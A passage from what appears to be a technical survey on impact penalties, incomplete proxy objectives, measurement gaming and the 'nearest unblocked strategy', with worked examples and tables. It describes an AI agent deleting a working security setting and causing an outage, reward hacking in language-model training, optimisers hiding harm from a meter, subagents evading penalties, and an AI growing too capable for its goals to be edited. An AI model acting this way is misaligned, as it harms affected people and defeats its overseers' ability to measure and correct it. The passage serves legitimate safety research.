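| AUP, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, no simulated future | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Most of the agents with a penalty had a perfect model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead. They used 30 random auxiliary rewards, although five were enough in the crate test.

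The table supports the choice of baseline more than it supports AUP over relative reachability. Relative reachability failed two tests because it used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five if it followed AUP on both points. Krakovna and colleagues' tests likewise support the choice of baseline, since both measures did well on the sushi, vase and box grids when they used stepwise inaction.

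Krakovna and colleagues chose each penalty's coefficient by checking the agent's true performance, which included the harm that the reward left out. A designer worried about unlisted harms couldn't make that check. Each grid was also tiny and tested for only one side effect, which the researchers already had in mind.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, but its reward does not depend on what happens to fragile green patterns elsewhere on the grid. The side-effect score compares the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have arisen without the agent.

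Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained five kinds of agent on four SafeLife tasks. Two had no penalty and used the standard learning algorithms PPO and DQN. The third used PPO with AUP and a single auxiliary reward. For that reward, they let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, and used this number as the reward. The fourth agent's auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of a simplified screen image. The fifth was penalised for every cell that differed from its starting state.

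The table compares the third agent with the unpenalised PPO agent.

| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Task reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

The agent with the starting-state penalty caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and fourth tasks, but earned less reward. Nothing changed by itself in those environments, so the starting state was a suitable baseline. On the third task, where new cells kept appearing, this agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. AUP's advantage was clearest in the environment that changed by itself, as the sushi example suggests.

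Turner and colleagues scored the agents in the same environments they had trained in, usually sets of eight. In a further experiment, side effects tended to increase with the number of training environments, although AUP still caused fewer than PPO. AUP also worked worse in SafeLife with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, and the researchers had no firm explanation. This fits poorly with the theory that AUP works by protecting the ability to pursue many goals, because more auxiliary rewards should then help, as they did in the small grids.

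### Language-model agents

Software agents built on language models can make damaging changes too. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) presents 365 tasks that test whether agents damage correct work after someone wrongly blames it for a problem. In one example, a manager blames an error on a security certificate setting that works correctly. The agent recognises that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, but deletes it anyway and causes an outage. A penalty measured against doing nothing would count this outage, but also a repair the system needed.

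In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP to a language-model agent playing a text adventure, using smaller models' ratings on matters such as honesty and fairness. They found that the agent committed about 40% fewer ethical violations while earning a similar reward.

### Which changes count

An impact penalty is supposed to save the designer from listing harms, but every measure gives some changes more weight than others. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose penalty depends on the mass of its waste. Suppose the plant can choose between two reactions that each make a product worth 10. One releases 2 tonnes of toxic waste and the other releases 5 tonnes of harmless oxygen. With a penalty of λ per tonne, their scores are 10 − 2λ and 10 − 5λ, so the plant chooses the toxic reaction whenever λ is between 0 and 5. Above 5 it shuts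 down, so no positive λ makes it choose the harmless reaction.

The penalty also discourages beneficial changes that nobody planned. If the optimiser found a free way for the plant to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would count against using it.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose measuring so many variables that none of them needs an exact definition. This might stop an AI that tries to take over the world, because a takeover would disturb a great many of them. This approach doesn't help with the chemical plant, where the more harmful reaction can be the one that changes less. Freezing every attribute that the objective leaves out can provably prevent losses under some conditions, but the designer still has to decide what the attributes are.

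Random auxiliary rewards aren't chosen to reflect any values, but they don't fully avoid the problem because the way the designer represents the world still matters. The two AUP agents in SafeLife differed mainly in how they turned the screen into a reward, and the one with random weights only slightly reduced side effects on three of the four tasks. A designer could choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what people care about, but Lindner and colleagues point out that these are as easy to get wrong as the original reward. They also suggest having the agent ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is large.

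### Tasks that require a large change

A strict impact penalty would discourage curing a common disease, because the cure would transform many lives. Krakovna and colleagues answer that a penalty, unlike a constraint, can be outweighed by a large reward, so an agent can still make necessary changes. For example, it can break eggs to make an omelette but walk around a vase when breaking it would save only a little time. However, a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for a major change could also outweigh the penalty for serious side effects.

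A deeper problem, according to Armstrong and Levinstein, is that the news that an AI has done something might by itself affect economic policy and the future of AI research. There might then be no useful action with a low impact. They therefore propose exempting particular effects from the penalty. The simplest exemption covers whatever message the AI sends, but that message could be dangerous.

A narrower exemption covers only success. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and the AI's owners announce whether that stock did better than all the others. The AI compares only worlds in which they announce a success. Such worlds can occur without the AI, because a random choice would succeed one time in a thousand. The AI is not penalised for making success more likely, but it is still penalised for any other unusual change.

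They also describe two AIs that aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each considers only the case in which the other is off and the laser would miss, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact. In reality both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe each other, because their behaviour is then hard to predict.

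### Many agents and hidden helpers

The laser example also shows that several agents can together do great harm while each has a low impact by its own measure. Suppose 100 factories discharge waste into a river, and the fish die if more than 50 do so. Removing any one factory would not save the fish, so no factory's own impact includes their deaths. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers can handle combined impacts by making each AI indifferent to the existence of the others. But they call this a patch and say it would be very useful to prove that no further problems remain.

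Armstrong later raised a related objection about subagents, the helpers an agent builds. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, so it may miss what its subagents can do. Suppose a factory robot could collect 10 points of an auxiliary reward, then builds a powerful second robot. If the second robot obeys the first, the first might now be able to collect 30 points, and the penalty is 20. But if the second robot pursues the task by itself and ignores the first robot's orders, the number of points the first could collect can stay at 10, with no penalty. The second robot could even assist or obstruct the first to keep that number at 10.

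Stepwise inaction makes this worse, because the helper will keep working even if the first robot does nothing, so the baseline includes the helper's later actions. Simulating the future at the point when the first robot builds the helper would bring those actions into the comparison, but AUP would still count only their effect on the first robot's abilities.

The designer could count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, but this requires a definition of "helper" that includes disguised helpers and excludes ordinary tools and other people's machines. Armstrong and Levinstein's original baseline is less exposed to this objection because it compares whole worlds, so it can include the effects of everything the AI builds. But the AI calculates that penalty using its own forecasts, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what would happen if it modified the part of itself that makes those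 forecasts. They are not fully reassured by the argument that a low-impact AI should ensure that its future versions also have a low impact.

### Setting the coefficient

Even with a good measure, the designer has to choose the penalty coefficient. A cautious designer might start with one so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI may go directly from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. For example, when the coefficient falls below 5 for the plant with settings of off, half and full, the best setting changes straight from off to full.

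Limiting the task score can help, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein give it a maximum. If the plant gained 0.9 at half capacity and 1 at full capacity, with damage still 1 and 2, half capacity would be best for any penalty coefficient between 0.1 and 0.9. But this works only if a modest plan can score close to the maximum.

Turner and colleagues' scale makes the coefficient λ easier to interpret. In most of their small grids, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so finishing the task earned 1 − λ, and no agent finished when λ was above 1. It seemed to them that a designer could lower λ until the agent became effective. Lindner and colleagues object that lowering it in fixed steps might skip the safe range.

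SafeLife did have a usable range of λ. Raising its final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it much further made the agent stop moving. The researchers could compare these settings because SafeLife scores damage to the green cells, but a designer worried about unknown side effects has no such score.

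## Costs left out of the objective or given the wrong weight

Without an impact penalty, an objective counts only the costs that someone knew about and wrote down. In the factory example, a hidden cost to a nearby village reduced the net value from 12.25 to 10. The loss was modest because the owner gained less and less from each extra unit and soon stopped. An optimiser with more ways to raise its score might cause a much larger loss.

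Economists know a similar problem from contracts, which never cover everything that might happen. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) attributes the gaps in contracts to people's mistakes, terms that are hard to enforce, and the expense of thinking through and drafting every clause. Similarly, designers of objectives make errors, some things they value are hard to measure, and engineering is expensive. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had argued in 2019 that research on incomplete contracts should help with designing objectives. But a court can often fill a gap in a contract with the term both sides would have expected, while an optimiser has no equivalent unless someone builds one.

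### What happens to an unlisted attribute

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A state *s* gives a value for each attribute, and *U*(*s*) is its true utility. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* stands for resource use, not harm. *C* rises with every attribute, so improving one leaves fewer resources for the others. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, called its floor.

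The designer gives the optimiser a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The optimiser changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it lists. If the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute, which would increase its score, so the state could not have been final. This happens even if the proxy gives the unlisted attribute no weight rather than penalising it.

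### A recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard, so the designers may include only some of the attributes in the objective.

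Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the objective gives equal weight to everything it lists. The optimiser then divides the resources equally among the *J* listed attributes. Each reaches 10/√*J*, and the total is 10√*J*:

| Attributes listed | Value of each listed attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.77 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |

Whether an incomplete objective does harm depends partly on what it replaces. Suppose the system starts as a plain chronological feed, with revenue and engagement at 3 and diversity and well-being at 6, for a total of 18. An objective that lists three of the four attributes, all correctly weighted, then leaves people worse off than the feed did. If all four attributes had started at 3, for a total of 12, an objective that lists only two would have been an improvement.

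The harm also comes late. The table follows one path that the optimiser could take from the plain feed when it counts only revenue and engagement:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimiser first uses spare resources, then makes trades that people would welcome. Lowering diversity from 6 to 5 frees 11 units of resources, more than enough to raise revenue from 3 to 4. At the end, lowering diversity from 1 to 0 frees only one unit, which raises revenue by 0.07. Gaining the last 0.14 points of proxy score lowers true utility by nearly 1.9 points. Someone who watched only the score would see it rise throughout, with no sign that the best outcome was at a score of 10.

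### How far utility can fall

In this example, true utility is always at least 10 when the optimiser finishes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's best-known claim, which is much stronger, is that optimising an incomplete proxy can make true utility arbitrarily low. Their Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which this happens.

The theorem requires that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of states that would be possible without the floors and are worth at least *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than *u*. The condition holds if and only if, for every *u*, every incomplete proxy and every unlisted attribute, there is some level *B* such that full optimisation drives true utility to *u* or lower whenever the attribute's floor is below *B*.

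The main half of the proof has four steps:

1. Among the possible states worth at least *u*, find the one with the highest proxy score. Compactness guarantees that there is one.
2. Lower the unlisted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed one. The proxy score is now higher.
3. The new state must be worth less than *u*, because no state worth *u* or more scores this high.
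4. If the floor is low enough to allow the new state, an optimiser that maximises the proxy will score at least as high, so it also ends below *u*.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a simpler example with two attributes, such as happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True utility is *x* + *y*, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is *x* alone. Neth puts the floor at zero, but lowering it shows what Theorem 2 adds:

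| Floor for beauty | Happiness at the proxy's maximum | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

However far beauty falls below zero, happiness gains less than 0.08. The optimiser still makes the trade, because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

Utility can therefore become arbitrarily low only if an omitted attribute can fall very far. The recommender has no such attribute. Even without a floor at zero, no attribute could fall below −10, because its square would exceed 100, and the total could never be less than −20. The optimiser wouldn't push an attribute below zero anyway, because the square of a negative number is positive, so a further fall would use up resources instead of freeing them. Some real costs are also limited, such as the loss of a river's fish, while others, such as a debt, can keep growing.

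### Freezing what the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that an incomplete objective is safe if the optimiser can't change anything the objective leaves out. In their Proposition 2, the omitted attributes keep their starting values and the proxy is the true utility with those values filled in, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

In the recommender, freezing diversity and well-being at 6 leaves 28 units of resources for revenue and engagement, which rise to 3.74 each. The total rises from 18 to 19.5. It can't reach the maximum of 20, because that would require diversity and well-being to fall from 6 to 5.

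The result assumes that the optimiser can hold steady a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which is much of what the designer was trying to achieve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. Holding an attribute steady requires less than listing it, because the designer needn't know how much it is worth. But something still has to detect when the attribute changes, and this was a difficulty for the impact penalties in the previous section.

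Proposition 2 also assumes that the proxy weights the listed attributes correctly. If it gave revenue ten times the weight of engagement, revenue would rise to 5.27 and engagement would fall to 0.53. The total would be 17.8, slightly worse than the plain feed, even though diversity and well-being would be unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is for the designer to revise the proxy at regular intervals.

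### Every cost listed, but with the wrong weight

Suppose the designers manage to list all four attributes but give revenue too much weight:

| Weight on revenue (others have 1) | Revenue | Each other attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 5.36 | 4.87 | 19.98 |
| 2 | 7.56 | 3.78 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 8.66 | 2.89 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 9.85 | 0.99 | 12.8 |

An error of 10% does almost no harm. Tripling the weight does exactly as much harm as leaving one attribute out.

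Small errors are not always so harmless. Suppose the correct penalty coefficient is λ but the designer uses a smaller one, λ′. Let *x*\* be the best choice and *y* the one the optimiser makes. Because *y* has the highest score under λ′:

*G*(*y*) − λ′ · *C*(*y*) ≥ *G*(*x*\*) − λ′ · *C*(*x*\*)

Here *C* is again the measured cost. Rearranging gives a limit on how much true value the error can lose:

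loss ≤ (λ − λ′) · (*C*(*y*) − *C*(*x*\*))

The loss is at most the error in the coefficient times the extra cost that the optimiser causes, so a coefficient that is accurate enough for a small optimiser may not be accurate enough for a large one. If the original factory's regulator charges 0.98 per unit of damage instead of 1, output rises from 5 to 5.05 and the loss is only 0.003. The loss can be much larger in a plant where every unit brings a gain of 10 and does 10.1 of damage, however many it makes. With a coefficient of 1, this plant makes nothing. With 0.98, each unit adds about 0.1 to the score, so the plant makes as many as it can. The loss is 10 if it can make 100 units and 100,000 if it can make a million.

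Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study the worst that can happen when an objective includes every attribute people care about. Their "tradeoff proxy" is any continuous function, not necessarily a weighted sum, that increases with each of those attributes. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimising it ever harder brings the expected true value down to η (eta) or below in the limit, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

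Their theorem applies when the attributes are bounded. It uses the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a true value of η or less. The proof takes such a point and constructs a proxy whose only maximum is there.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its objective increases with the number of meals served and with customer satisfaction, and the agent has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients let it serve more meals but make customers less satisfied. Every point on the frontier between meals and satisfaction is optimal for some tradeoff proxy, including the point where the agent serves the most meals possible and satisfaction is zero.

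In the recommender, the lowest-value point on the frontier is all revenue, which is worth 10. An objective that rises with all four attributes can therefore do as badly as one that lists revenue alone, but no worse, because a tradeoff proxy always leads to the frontier. The restaurant may serve terrible meals, but it won't waste the budget and serve none. Cross and colleagues find that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only when the set of possible states has an unusual shape, which they describe as "not terribly natural".

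### Agreement on almost every outcome

A designer could instead judge a proxy by how often it agrees with people. Cross and colleagues show why a high rate of agreement may not be enough. In their example, two trains approach a junction and an agent controls two switches:

| Setting | Value to people | Value under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
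| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is right about three settings out of four, but an agent that maximises it crashes the trains.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, and don't value all states equally, there is always a catastrophic proxy that gives the wrong value to only one state. The designer can therefore exclude catastrophic proxies only by requiring the proxy to match people's values on every state. A system of 30 on-off switches has more than a billion states, so a test on a random sample would probably miss a single error, while an optimiser that searches for the highest score would find it. The requirement is less strict if people rate many states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then misjudge all of those as well.

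If states vary continuously, no level of agreement with the true values short of perfection rules out a catastrophic proxy. Someone could take a function very close to the true values and add a spike at the worst state, thin enough to keep the rate of disagreement below any limit above zero.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable optimiser to make it safe. They describe a coding agent that manages the software for an energy grid and earns reward for preventing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

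One result concerns objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. It assumes that the true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1, and that the optimiser knows its environment and maximises a proxy for that reward. The proxy can't carry more bits of information about the true reward than there are bits in the message the designer sends, such as a file of human judgements.

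They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that follows an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function might rearrange the whole world to suit it. Marklund and colleagues count a result as catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold *v*, which lies between these two levels of performance. Let *w* be the average true reward from maximising the best reward function anyone could choose without knowing the true one, plus half its standard deviation. Their bound is:

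information ≥ (1/*p*) · *D*(*v*, *w*)

*D*(*v*, *w*) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *v* and one that lands heads with probability *w*. It grows roughly with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has a best chance of being produced by a fully informed agent, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and *p* is the highest such average for any outcome. The designer has to identify roughly 1/*p* safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be out of reach.

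A simplified version of the proof shows where the two factors come from. Suppose 95% of policies are safe, so choosing one at random is fairly safe, but only 1% of outcomes are safe. The designer wants the optimiser to reach a safe outcome at least 90% of the time.

1. Deal the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups and pick one group at random. Only the outcomes in that group are attainable, so *p* is 1/1,000.
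2. The designer writes the proxy without knowing which group it will be. The optimiser then chooses the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score.
3. Across the 1,000 groups, the top-scoring outcome must therefore be safe 90% of the time on average, instead of 1%.
4. Achieving this for one group takes at least *D*(0.9, 0.01), or about 5.5 bits. What the designer conveys about one group reveals nothing about the others, so the total is at least 5,500 bits.

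That is less than a kilobyte, so the bound is prohibitive only if its factors are far larger. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But terabytes would be the length of a full description of one outcome, whereas the first factor counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, about ten if one in 1,000 is safe. The second factor could still make the bound enormous, because the chance of producing any particular fully specified sequence of future events may be tiny.

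The theorem's independence assumption matters most here. It requires the true reward of each outcome to be independent of the rewards of all the others, so learning that a blackout at noon is bad would tell us nothing about a blackout at one minute past noon. It also requires the true reward to be independent of which outcomes are attainable.

A second theorem partly relaxes the first of these requirements by grouping similar outcomes into cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same reward, but different cells remain independent. The bound keeps its form, except that *p* is now the chance of reaching a cell. If a capable agent could almost always reach some cell, the factor 1/*p* would shrink to about 1.

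Marklund and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because they expect similar outcomes to be attainable or unattainable together, in which case reaching a cell is no easier than reaching one of its outcomes. That is plausible for a narrow cell, such as two sets of logs that differ by one timestamp, but less so for a broad one, such as every future in which the power stays on and nobody touches the safety thresholds, which can be reached in many different ways. Independence between cells also rules out general principles that apply to many kinds of outcome. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work, so the size of the bound for a realistic objective is still unknown.

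### Testing the general argument

These results support a common argument for expecting harm from imperfect objectives:

1. The objective omits a cost that people care about or gives it the wrong weight.
2. The optimiser can raise its score by making that cost worse.
3. The optimiser is capable enough to keep doing so until its score is as high as possible.
4. By then, the extra harm outweighs everything the optimiser has improved.
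5. The optimiser therefore leaves people worse off than they were before.

The comparison with contracts gives reason to expect some gap or error in any objective for a complicated task. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually correct a failure once someone has identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to find them all in advance.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the optimiser can always gain by making an omitted cost worse, because all attributes compete for the same resources. Real attributes don't always compete. If contented users visit more often, a recommender that counts only revenue can gain by protecting their well-being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against assuming that a measure is safe to maximise because it correlates positively with the target in some reference setting. It also rejects the claims that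 every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimisation always makes things worse. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

These theorems assume that the optimiser reaches its highest possible score, which most practical systems don't do. They describe what happens in the long run, not how soon the harm begins. Neth notes that showing how soon would require stronger assumptions about the optimisation process. An optimiser that stops early may do only good, and the KL penalties and quantilizers described earlier are ways to limit how far it optimises. Marklund and colleagues add that developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising an objective when people use it, although some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were.

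Neth's main criticism is of the claim that the harm outweighs the improvements. He thinks compactness is the wrong condition for this claim, too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee that anyone ends up worse off. In his example with the floor at zero, compactness holds whether maximising happiness alone makes the world better or worse. A world that starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty rises in value from 4 to 4.25, while one that starts with 3 units of each falls from 6 to 4.25.

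The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any true utility with a lower limit. If that limit is zero, the set of states worth at least zero includes every possible state, and without the floors that set is unbounded. Neth replaces *x* + *y* with a function that ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. The optimiser ends up in the same state, and people still prefer other states to it, but compactness fails.

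Some failures of compactness are harmless. If the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*, each unit moved from *x* to *y* adds 1 to true utility. Maximising *y* is therefore the best policy however low the floor for *x* is, even though the proxy omits *x* and people value it.

Neth proposes two other conditions. "Minimal Balance" holds if every best possible state has at least one unlisted attribute above its floor. Theorem 1 then implies that maximising the proxy misses the best outcome, but people may still gain overall. "Actual Balance" holds if some unlisted attribute is above its floor now, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off.

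The recommender whose objective omits only well-being meets Actual Balance if it starts as the plain feed, because the feed is worth 18 and the best state with no well-being is worth 17.3. It doesn't meet the condition if all four attributes start at 3. Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it requires that no other gain can make up for losing the attribute. Its advantage is that people can examine it one attribute at a time, and they only need to rank states, not assign them numbers.

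With numerical utilities, a designer can also work out whether a better objective is worth pursuing. Neth calls the gap between the best possible outcome and the proxy's outcome the ideal proxy loss, which here is 20 − 17.3 = 2.7. Finding and maximising the true utility is worthwhile if it costs no more than 2.7. The actual proxy loss, measured against the starting point, is 0.7.

Where Theorem 2 applies, every proxy that omits an attribute with a low enough floor does harm. Cross and colleagues prove only that some catastrophic proxy meets their conditions, which leaves open whether a designer is likely to end up with one. They acknowledge that the function with a thin spike is not natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to serve people well if the test of agreement is strict.

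Estimating the chance of a catastrophic proxy would require knowing how often training produces each possible function. One proposal is to give more weight to simpler functions, because there is evidence that machine learning favours them. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and one could make the probability of a given function almost as high or as low as one liked by choosing the language. An estimate would need a further assumption about which language matches the training process.

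## When the measured cost is gamed

Even a designer who lists every cost and weights each one correctly still has to measure them. The objective then contains a reading *M*(*x*) in place of the cost *C*(*x*):

maximise *G*(*x*) − λ · *M*(*x*)

An optimiser can lower the measured cost by doing less harm or by changing the measurement so that it no longer tracks the harm. The objective rewards both equally, so the optimiser selects whichever sacrifices less of the rest of the objective.

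*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same choice for a reward learned from human preferences:

*r* = α · *q* + (1 − α) · *s*

Here *q* is how acceptable an answer actually is, and *s* is a feature that people happened to reward but that doesn't make answers acceptable. If α is 0.8, a unit of *q* adds 0.8 to the reward and a unit of *s* adds 0.2. An optimiser therefore gains more by raising *s* than *q* whenever a unit of *s* takes less than a quarter of the effort. In the paper's example, training on such a reward makes acceptable answers rarer, even though the reward had seemed to predict them well.

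### A pipe past the meter

Suppose the factory's regulator charges λ per unit of recorded damage, and the owner can spend 30 on a pipe that carries all the waste around the meter. Without the pipe, the owner's best output is 10/(1 + λ), for a score of 50/(1 + λ). With the pipe, the owner makes 10 units, gains 50 and scores 20 after paying for the pipe.

| λ | Pipe | Output | Recorded damage | Actual damage | Owner's score | Net social value |
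|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | No | 6.67 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 1 | No | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | Yes | 10 | 0 | 50 | 20 | −30 |

The pipe becomes the better option for the owner once λ exceeds 1.5. A regulator who thinks harm to the river should count double would set λ at 2 and expect an output of 3⅓. Instead, the owner uses the pipe, and damage to the river is four times what it was when λ was 1, while the meter shows none. This happens because each further cut in output costs the owner more than the last, while the price of the pipe doesn't depend on how much waste it hides.

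The regulator can't work out the figure of 1.5 without knowing that a pipe is possible and what it costs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) similarly claims that, for general-purpose AI, nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy further becomes harmful. A regulator who sometimes tested the river itself could at least notice after passing that point.

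A limit on recorded damage has the same weakness, but the owner has less reason to evade it. A charge of 1 per unit of damage and a damage limit of 12.5 both lead to an output of 5. The owner keeps 25 under the charge and 37.5 under the limit, because the charge also applies to the damage that the limit allows. A pipe is therefore worth building if it costs less than 25 under the charge, or less than 12.5 under the limit. Tightening the limit to 2 would leave the owner with 18, and the original pipe would be worth building.

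### Nearest unblocked strategy

The regulator could keep λ at 2 and ban the pipe. Cutting output would then give the owner a score of 16.7, so any other way to hide all the waste is worth using if it costs less than 33.3. Suppose the owner could also discharge waste at night when the meter is off, or take it by lorry to a point below the meter:

| Banned so far | Owner's best remaining option | Owner's score | Actual damage |
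|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pipe, at a cost of 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Pipe | Night discharge, at a cost of 31 | 19 | 50 |
| Pipe and night discharge | Lorries, at a cost of 32 | 18 | 50 |
| All three | Output of 3⅓ | 16.7 | 5.6 |

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". Banning an option doesn't change why it scored well, and similar options usually score well for the same reason, so the optimiser moves to the best option just outside the forbidden region.

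Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the pattern with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and its programmers add a 100-point penalty for this. It turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on any list. After further patches, it considers building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to do it, and advertising the drug. After one more patch, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem seems solved. It then becomes too capable for anyone to edit its goals, and discovers that it can alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

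An objective *U*ᵢ has an undesirable optimum *X*ᵢ, so the programmers add a penalty *P*ᵢ that excludes it. The new objective, *U*ᵢ₊₁, has an optimum that looks acceptable until the AI gains more options. One of these options, *X*ᵢ₊₁, then scores best, and it differs from *X*ᵢ just enough to avoid the penalty.

### When patching works

Patching worked at the factory because only three tricks had a cost below 33.3. It can work when there are few failures, someone can recognise each one, and the designer can still repair the damage and change the objective after each.

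Arbital notes that in noughts and crosses, a programmer can check all nine squares and confirm that none is strategically equivalent to the centre, so a program barred from playing there has no close substitute. In the real world, nobody can check every chemical or scheme that could substitute for heroin. Chess also has too many positions to check, but a program can identify a win exactly, so its designers don't need an endless list of patches to define good play. A ban can still fail if the program plays badly. If an early chess program kept throwing its queen to the right edge for some strange reason, banning that might make it use the left edge instead.

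The other two conditions can also fail. The pipe brings the meter's reading to zero, so a regulator who looks only at the meter has no reason to search for a pipe. If the first night of unmetered waste kills every fish, banning the pipe the next morning is too late to save them. A complete list of bans can also become incomplete when the optimiser gains new abilities.

The entry's alternative is a whitelist, which lets the AI use only strategies that people have approved. For example, the regulator could let the owner vary only output. This would rule out the pipe, but also a cleaner production process that nobody had thought to list.

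In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with most of the argument but doubted that anyone would build a maximiser with ad hoc penalties, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He saw the problem as a reason to avoid systems that maximise an explicit objective.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) nevertheless tried something similar in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Throughout a language model's training, they added new penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. With the penalties, training remained useful for longer and the final results were better. The conditions suited patching because another language model could recognise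 the habits and a bad draft did no lasting harm.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers need more than ad hoc patches, because optimisers will inevitably exploit a flawed proxy. But one remedy it reviews, continually updating the evaluator as the model changes, is close to what Baldo and colleagues did.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

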